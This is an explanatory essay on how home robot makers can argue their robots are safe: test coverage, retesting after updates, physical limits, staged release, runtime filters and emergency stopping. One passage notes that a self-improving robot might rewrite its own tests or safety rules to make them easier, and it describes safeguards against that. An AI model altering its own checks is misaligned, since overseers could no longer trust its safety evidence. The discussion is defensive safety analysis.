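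Some tests do predict harm, as the comparison of car crash tests with real collisions showed. The force of a robot's bumper depends on the robot's weight, speed and padding, which are much the same in a laboratory and a living room. Whether the robot notices a cat depends on the cat, the rug and the light, which vary from home to home, so passing a detection test predicts less. A polished demonstration predicts even less because, as Koetsier points out, it shows only what the robot can do under ideal conditions.

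Few companies can run enough tests before launch to show that deaths or serious injuries are very rare. A company can instead use its tests to support a weaker claim, for example that the robot seldom breaks dishes, and base its claim about fatal injuries on something else, such as an arm too weak to cause them.

### A robot that changes after its tests

The fifth premise is the most likely to fail for a home robot, because its software, surroundings and parts all change after sale. Taken strictly, the premise is false for any robot with weekly updates. A change to one part can also affect others. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error in one stage of a robot's processing can spread to later stages that depend on it. For example, a new camera could impair the robot's grip even if the developers changed nothing else.

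Manufacturers can reply that a change doesn't affect everything. They need to repeat only the tests whose results it could alter. For a home robot, that might look like this:

| Change | Evidence that probably survives | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New gripper pads | Detection of people, bumper force | Slipping and squeezing, with wet and heavy objects |
| New camera | Bumper force, emergency stop button | Detection of people, pets, glass and stairs |
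| New motor firmware | Detection while standing still | Stopping distance, impact force, spills |
| New policy | Limits that separate hardware enforces | Everything the policy decides, such as grips and routes |
| Move to another home | Most hardware tests | Stairs, floor grip, lighting, reflective surfaces |

A new policy requires more retesting than any other change, and one may come out every week. Training a neural network to fold towels better may weaken the robot's grip on a glass, because the same internal numbers control both tasks.

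Developers can run the old and new versions of a robot's software through the same stored scenes. Suppose the old version breaks something in 20 of 2,000 scenes and the new one in 15. If the old version handled ten of those 15 scenes safely, the update fixed 15 problems but introduced ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on what broke, so the developers need to look at the individual scenes as well as the total.

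A dangerous update can also pass a strict test if developers keep adjusting and resubmitting it. Suppose each dangerous version has a 5% chance of passing. If developers submit 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company should therefore count failed attempts and make the test harder after each one. It should also keep some test scenes hidden from the developers.

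The claim about the coding agent covers three months of future updates, so evidence about the current version alone can't support it. The company also has to show that its update procedure stops dangerous versions. It could test this by submitting 60 updates it knows are dangerous. If the procedure rejects all 60, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of dangerous updates it misses, provided the planted faults resemble real ones.

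Robots that learn in the home change without an update from the manufacturer. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, distinguishes adjustments that end with the current task from changes that the robot keeps. A robot can keep changes without altering its neural network, for example by storing a lesson in memory or saving a program that worked. Its behaviour may therefore change even if the manufacturer freezes the network.

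According to the survey, such a robot can also mistake a failure for a success, which can lead its checking procedure to accept a harmful change. For example, a robot might chip a glass while loading the dishwasher, fail to notice, and save that grip for next time. The survey's safeguards include rejecting any change that breaks a safety rule or weakens an earlier skill. They also prevent the robot from changing the safety rules or an independent evaluator, because a robot that can rewrite its own tests might make them easier.

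If 100,000 robots each learn separately, there are soon 100,000 different versions. Each robot runs for about 730 hours a year, so a year without an accident shows only that its own accident rate is probably below about four per thousand hours. Manufacturers could let each robot learn harmless facts, such as which cupboard holds the plates, but have it send new movements to the company for testing. The robots would then improve more slowly, and their owners would have to let data leave the house.

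Tests of a large fleet can easily miss problems caused by wear because each robot runs for only a short time. The 100,000 home robots complete 3 million hours in 15 days, but each runs for only 30 hours. Even a perfect record would not reveal that gripper pads become slippery after 2,000 hours, or nearly three years of use. Laboratories can test robots with worn pads, scratched lenses and weak batteries. A robot can also check itself each morning, for instance by pulling on a spring to measure its grip, but it can detect only the kinds of wear that its engineers anticipated.

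### Making the worst accident tolerable

A manufacturer can rely less on testing if the robot is physically unable to cause the worst harms. A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A 60-kilogram robot moving at 1 metre per second has 30 joules. Halving both its mass and its speed reduces this to 3.75 joules, and a software update cannot reverse the reduction in mass.

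A speed limit reduces the risk of damage much less if the robot can fall over. If a 30-kilogram humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 206 joules, 55 times its kinetic energy when moving at half a metre per second. A low, wheeled robot would be safer in this respect but couldn't climb stairs.

Yang and colleagues mention a lawsuit in which Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at Figure AI, alleged that the company's humanoids could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Whether or not this is true, any robot that strong must rely on its software to prevent such blows near people, and the company would need evidence that they are extremely rare. It would need much less evidence for a robot with a weaker arm, but that robot couldn't lift a full laundry basket.

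Limiting the temperature of what a robot may carry also makes it safer but less useful. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission warns that water at 60 °C can cause third-degree burns in six seconds, while at 49 °C it takes about five minutes. A robot that refuses to carry anything hotter than 49 °C could bring a lukewarm drink, but it couldn't drain pasta.

Limits like these protect people much better than property. A very light push can tip over a tall vase, and an arm too weak to do that would be useless for most chores.

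Software can also reduce the harm from a failure by choosing where the failure would happen. Nguyen and colleagues evaluate a robot arm's path by combining the effort it takes with the harm expected if the arm drops its load. The safest of their four paths required the arm's joints to move 53% further than the shortest path. Another path was only 6% longer than the shortest and caused about a fourteenth as much harm in simulation. The arm dropped its load too rarely to give an exact ratio, but a small detour may greatly reduce harm. With the weight the researchers gave to predicted harm, however, a planner would still have chosen the shortest path, which was the most dangerous of the four.

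### Limiting exposure

Limiting the conditions in which a robot operates keeps it away from situations where it is dangerous or untested. A robot that works only while the family is out can't scald them, but it can still flood the kitchen or injure a pet left at home. The restriction also prevents useful work, such as helping someone out of a chair. The restriction supports a safety case only if the robot enforces it, because an owner may forget.

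Remote supervisors can step in when a robot is uncertain. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot that asks for help too readily can overwhelm its supervisors and cause delays. If each of 1,000 robots needs two minutes of help every hour, about 33 people will be busy at any time. If each needs two minutes of help every ten minutes, 200 people will be busy. Supervisors are also slower than a robot's automatic responses. With a half-second delay, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres before an operator's command reaches it. Supervisors can also make things worse, as Coco's operator did in Chicago by steering a robot through a bus shelter. Tsai and colleagues recommend that testers record outside intervention as a rescue, so that the robot doesn't get credit for it.

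In a staged release, a company sells a small number of robots first and expands only if they do well. Suppose a robot causes 20 serious injuries per million hours and each one runs for two hours a day. In three months, 1,000 robots would injure about four people, while 100,000 would injure 365, so starting small would let the company stop after the first few injuries. But if the rate were one per million hours, the first 1,000 robots would have an 83% chance of injuring nobody in that time, in which case the company would expand without having learned of the problem. Staged release therefore limits the damage an unsafe robot can do, but a first stage without injuries doesn't show that the robot is safe enough. The first buyers may also have fewer accidents than later ones because they are unusually careful or have no children.

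Companies can also release updates in stages. If 1,000 robots receive a new version a week before the others, together they run it for 14,000 hours in that week. That is enough to reveal a harm that happens once in a few thousand hours, but not one that happens once in a million hours.

### Filters that block dangerous movements

A runtime filter is a program that checks each movement command from the robot's policy before it reaches the motors. The filter predicts the movement's effect, then allows the movement, changes it or replaces it with a backup action such as a stop.

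One common type, the control barrier function, uses a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. If a robot must stay 0.3 metres from a person and the current distance is d, then h = d − 0.3. The filter requires h to shrink no faster than a fixed multiple of its current value. With a multiple of 2 per second, the highest permitted speed towards the person is

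v = 2 × (d − 0.3)

The robot may approach at 1 metre per second when it is 0.8 metres away and at 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.4 metres away, and it must stop at 0.3 metres. The same rule applies whatever policy proposed the movement, so it can stay in place when the policy is updated.

However, the filter protects only against hazards that its equations include. This one measures only the distance to people, so it would let the robot pull the lamp cord that drags a pitcher off the table. Other filters account for more. Tsai and colleagues describe one that restricted an arm's movements differently when it held a cup of water than when it held a dry sponge, and that kept the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave. All filters also need enough time and accurate information. If the camera misses the person, d is wrong and the formula permits a collision.

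A filter also needs a safe backup action, and stopping isn't always one. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, describe a robot carrying a hot pan when a child enters and moves towards its path. A crude rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop while it still held the pan. They would instead have it slow down, stay at least 1 metre from the child and put the pan down somewhere further away. Under the formula above, replacing 0.3 with 1.0 would make a robot 0.8 metres from the child back away at 0.4 metres per second.

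The way a robot stops can also cause a spill. *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) describes an experiment in which a robot arm moved an open cylinder, 8 cm wide and filled with water to a depth of 10 cm, along a curved path. The researchers triggered an emergency stop near the arm's top speed, about half a metre per second. When a controller that ignored the liquid stopped the arm in 0.73 seconds, the water rose 16.4 mm up the side and spilled.

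Hynninen and Kyrki's controller models the water as a pendulum and, 20 times a second, recalculates the best way to stop. Its 0.87-second stop cut the tilt from 22.3 degrees to 5.3, just above their 5-degree limit. If both controllers slowed the arm steadily, the gentler stop needed only about 3 cm more room. With hot coffee and a child nearby, the gentler stop would usually be better, unless the child was almost touching the arm.

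The result comes from one movement of a fixed arm. The method assumes that the arm may swing in any direction while stopping, so it could break a window in a narrow kitchen. It works best for nearly full containers with simple shapes, and many mugs have more complicated shapes. When the researchers deliberately made the pendulum in the model 50% too long, the real water tilted by 8.1 degrees, compared with 5.5 degrees in simulation. Testing this safety feature only in simulation would therefore have underestimated the effect of the error.

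Continuing to move can also be the wrong choice. Yang and colleagues describe a driverless taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian when it misjudged the situation and tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. The right backup action depends on what the robot is carrying and who is nearby, so testers need to check it when the robot is carrying full cups as well as empty ones.

### Whether safeguards should be separate

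Some researchers expect that sufficiently capable robots won't need separate safeguards. Many accidents in the home would come from misinterpreting a scene, and a better model interprets more scenes correctly. A capable policy might detect that a cord connects a lamp to a pitcher, which a filter that uses only distances cannot do. Kim and colleagues accept that training a model to respect people's intentions can greatly reduce bad behaviour.

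Tsai and colleagues reply that every robot eventually encounters a task it can't do, and that safety matters most at that point. A robot that can't deliver a hot drink should still put it down away from people. They call this safe non-completion, and want tests to distinguish it from dangerous failure and needless refusal. People may also give a more capable robot more dangerous jobs, so its accident rate may not fall as its skill improves.

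Kim and colleagues argue that training data seldom include catastrophic failures, so a policy can't reliably learn to avoid them all. They conclude that robots need safeguards separate from the policy, and propose one gate that checks plans and another that checks movements, neither of which the policy can bypass. Their household example is hypothetical, though, and doesn't prove that safeguards inside the model must fail. They also acknowledge that a safeguard built on a similar AI model may make the same mistakes as the policy, because both may have learned from the same data.

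Sinha and colleagues want developers to design for safety from the beginning, in the training data, sensors, body and memory as well as the safeguards. Most developers collect recordings of successful tasks, so a robot's training data may include thousands of glasses carried correctly and none dropped. A filter added at the end can't make up for a missing heat sensor. They also warn that two layers can together cause accidents that neither would cause alone, if they represent the scene differently or act at different times.

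The three positions are more compatible than they seem. The robot needs a capable model to recognise unusual dangers, and good sensors to supply that model with data. Separate safeguards help with the safety case, because engineers can test a force limiter once and keep most of the evidence when the policy changes. They would still have to test the whole robot, because the limiter and the policy can interfere with each other even if each is reliable on its own.

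### Safe enough compared with what

Driverless cars are usually compared with human drivers. Comparing a robot that carries drinks with people in the same way can mislead, because the robot may make more trips than people would. Suppose people spill a hot drink on someone once in 200,000 trips and a robot does so once in 400,000. The robot is twice as safe per trip, but if its owner sends it on five times as many trips because asking is easy, it will cause two and a half times as many scalds.

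The victims may change too. People who carry their own coffee often spill it on themselves, but a robot can only scald somebody else.

We hold ordinary appliances to a different standard. Most people expect a washing machine to be harmless while they are in another room, and wouldn't excuse one that injured a toddler on the grounds that human babysitters also make mistakes. This standard suits a robot vacuum but seems too strict for a robot that cooks, since we accept the danger of a hot stove because it is useful. However, a stove stays in one place, while a cooking robot may move around the home.

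The alternative to a particular robot may also be having no robot. Someone with a tremor who lives alone could then have to carry the kettle themselves, so even a robot that occasionally spills might reduce the danger. A visitor or the neighbour downstairs gets little or no benefit from the robot, so any added risk is a loss for them.

It seems fair to compare the owner's risk with the risk of doing the job another way, and to hold the robot to a stricter standard for people who didn't choose it. How much stricter is a question of values that testing can't settle. Under such a standard, the same robot could be safe enough for a woman living alone but not safe enough when her grandchildren visit.
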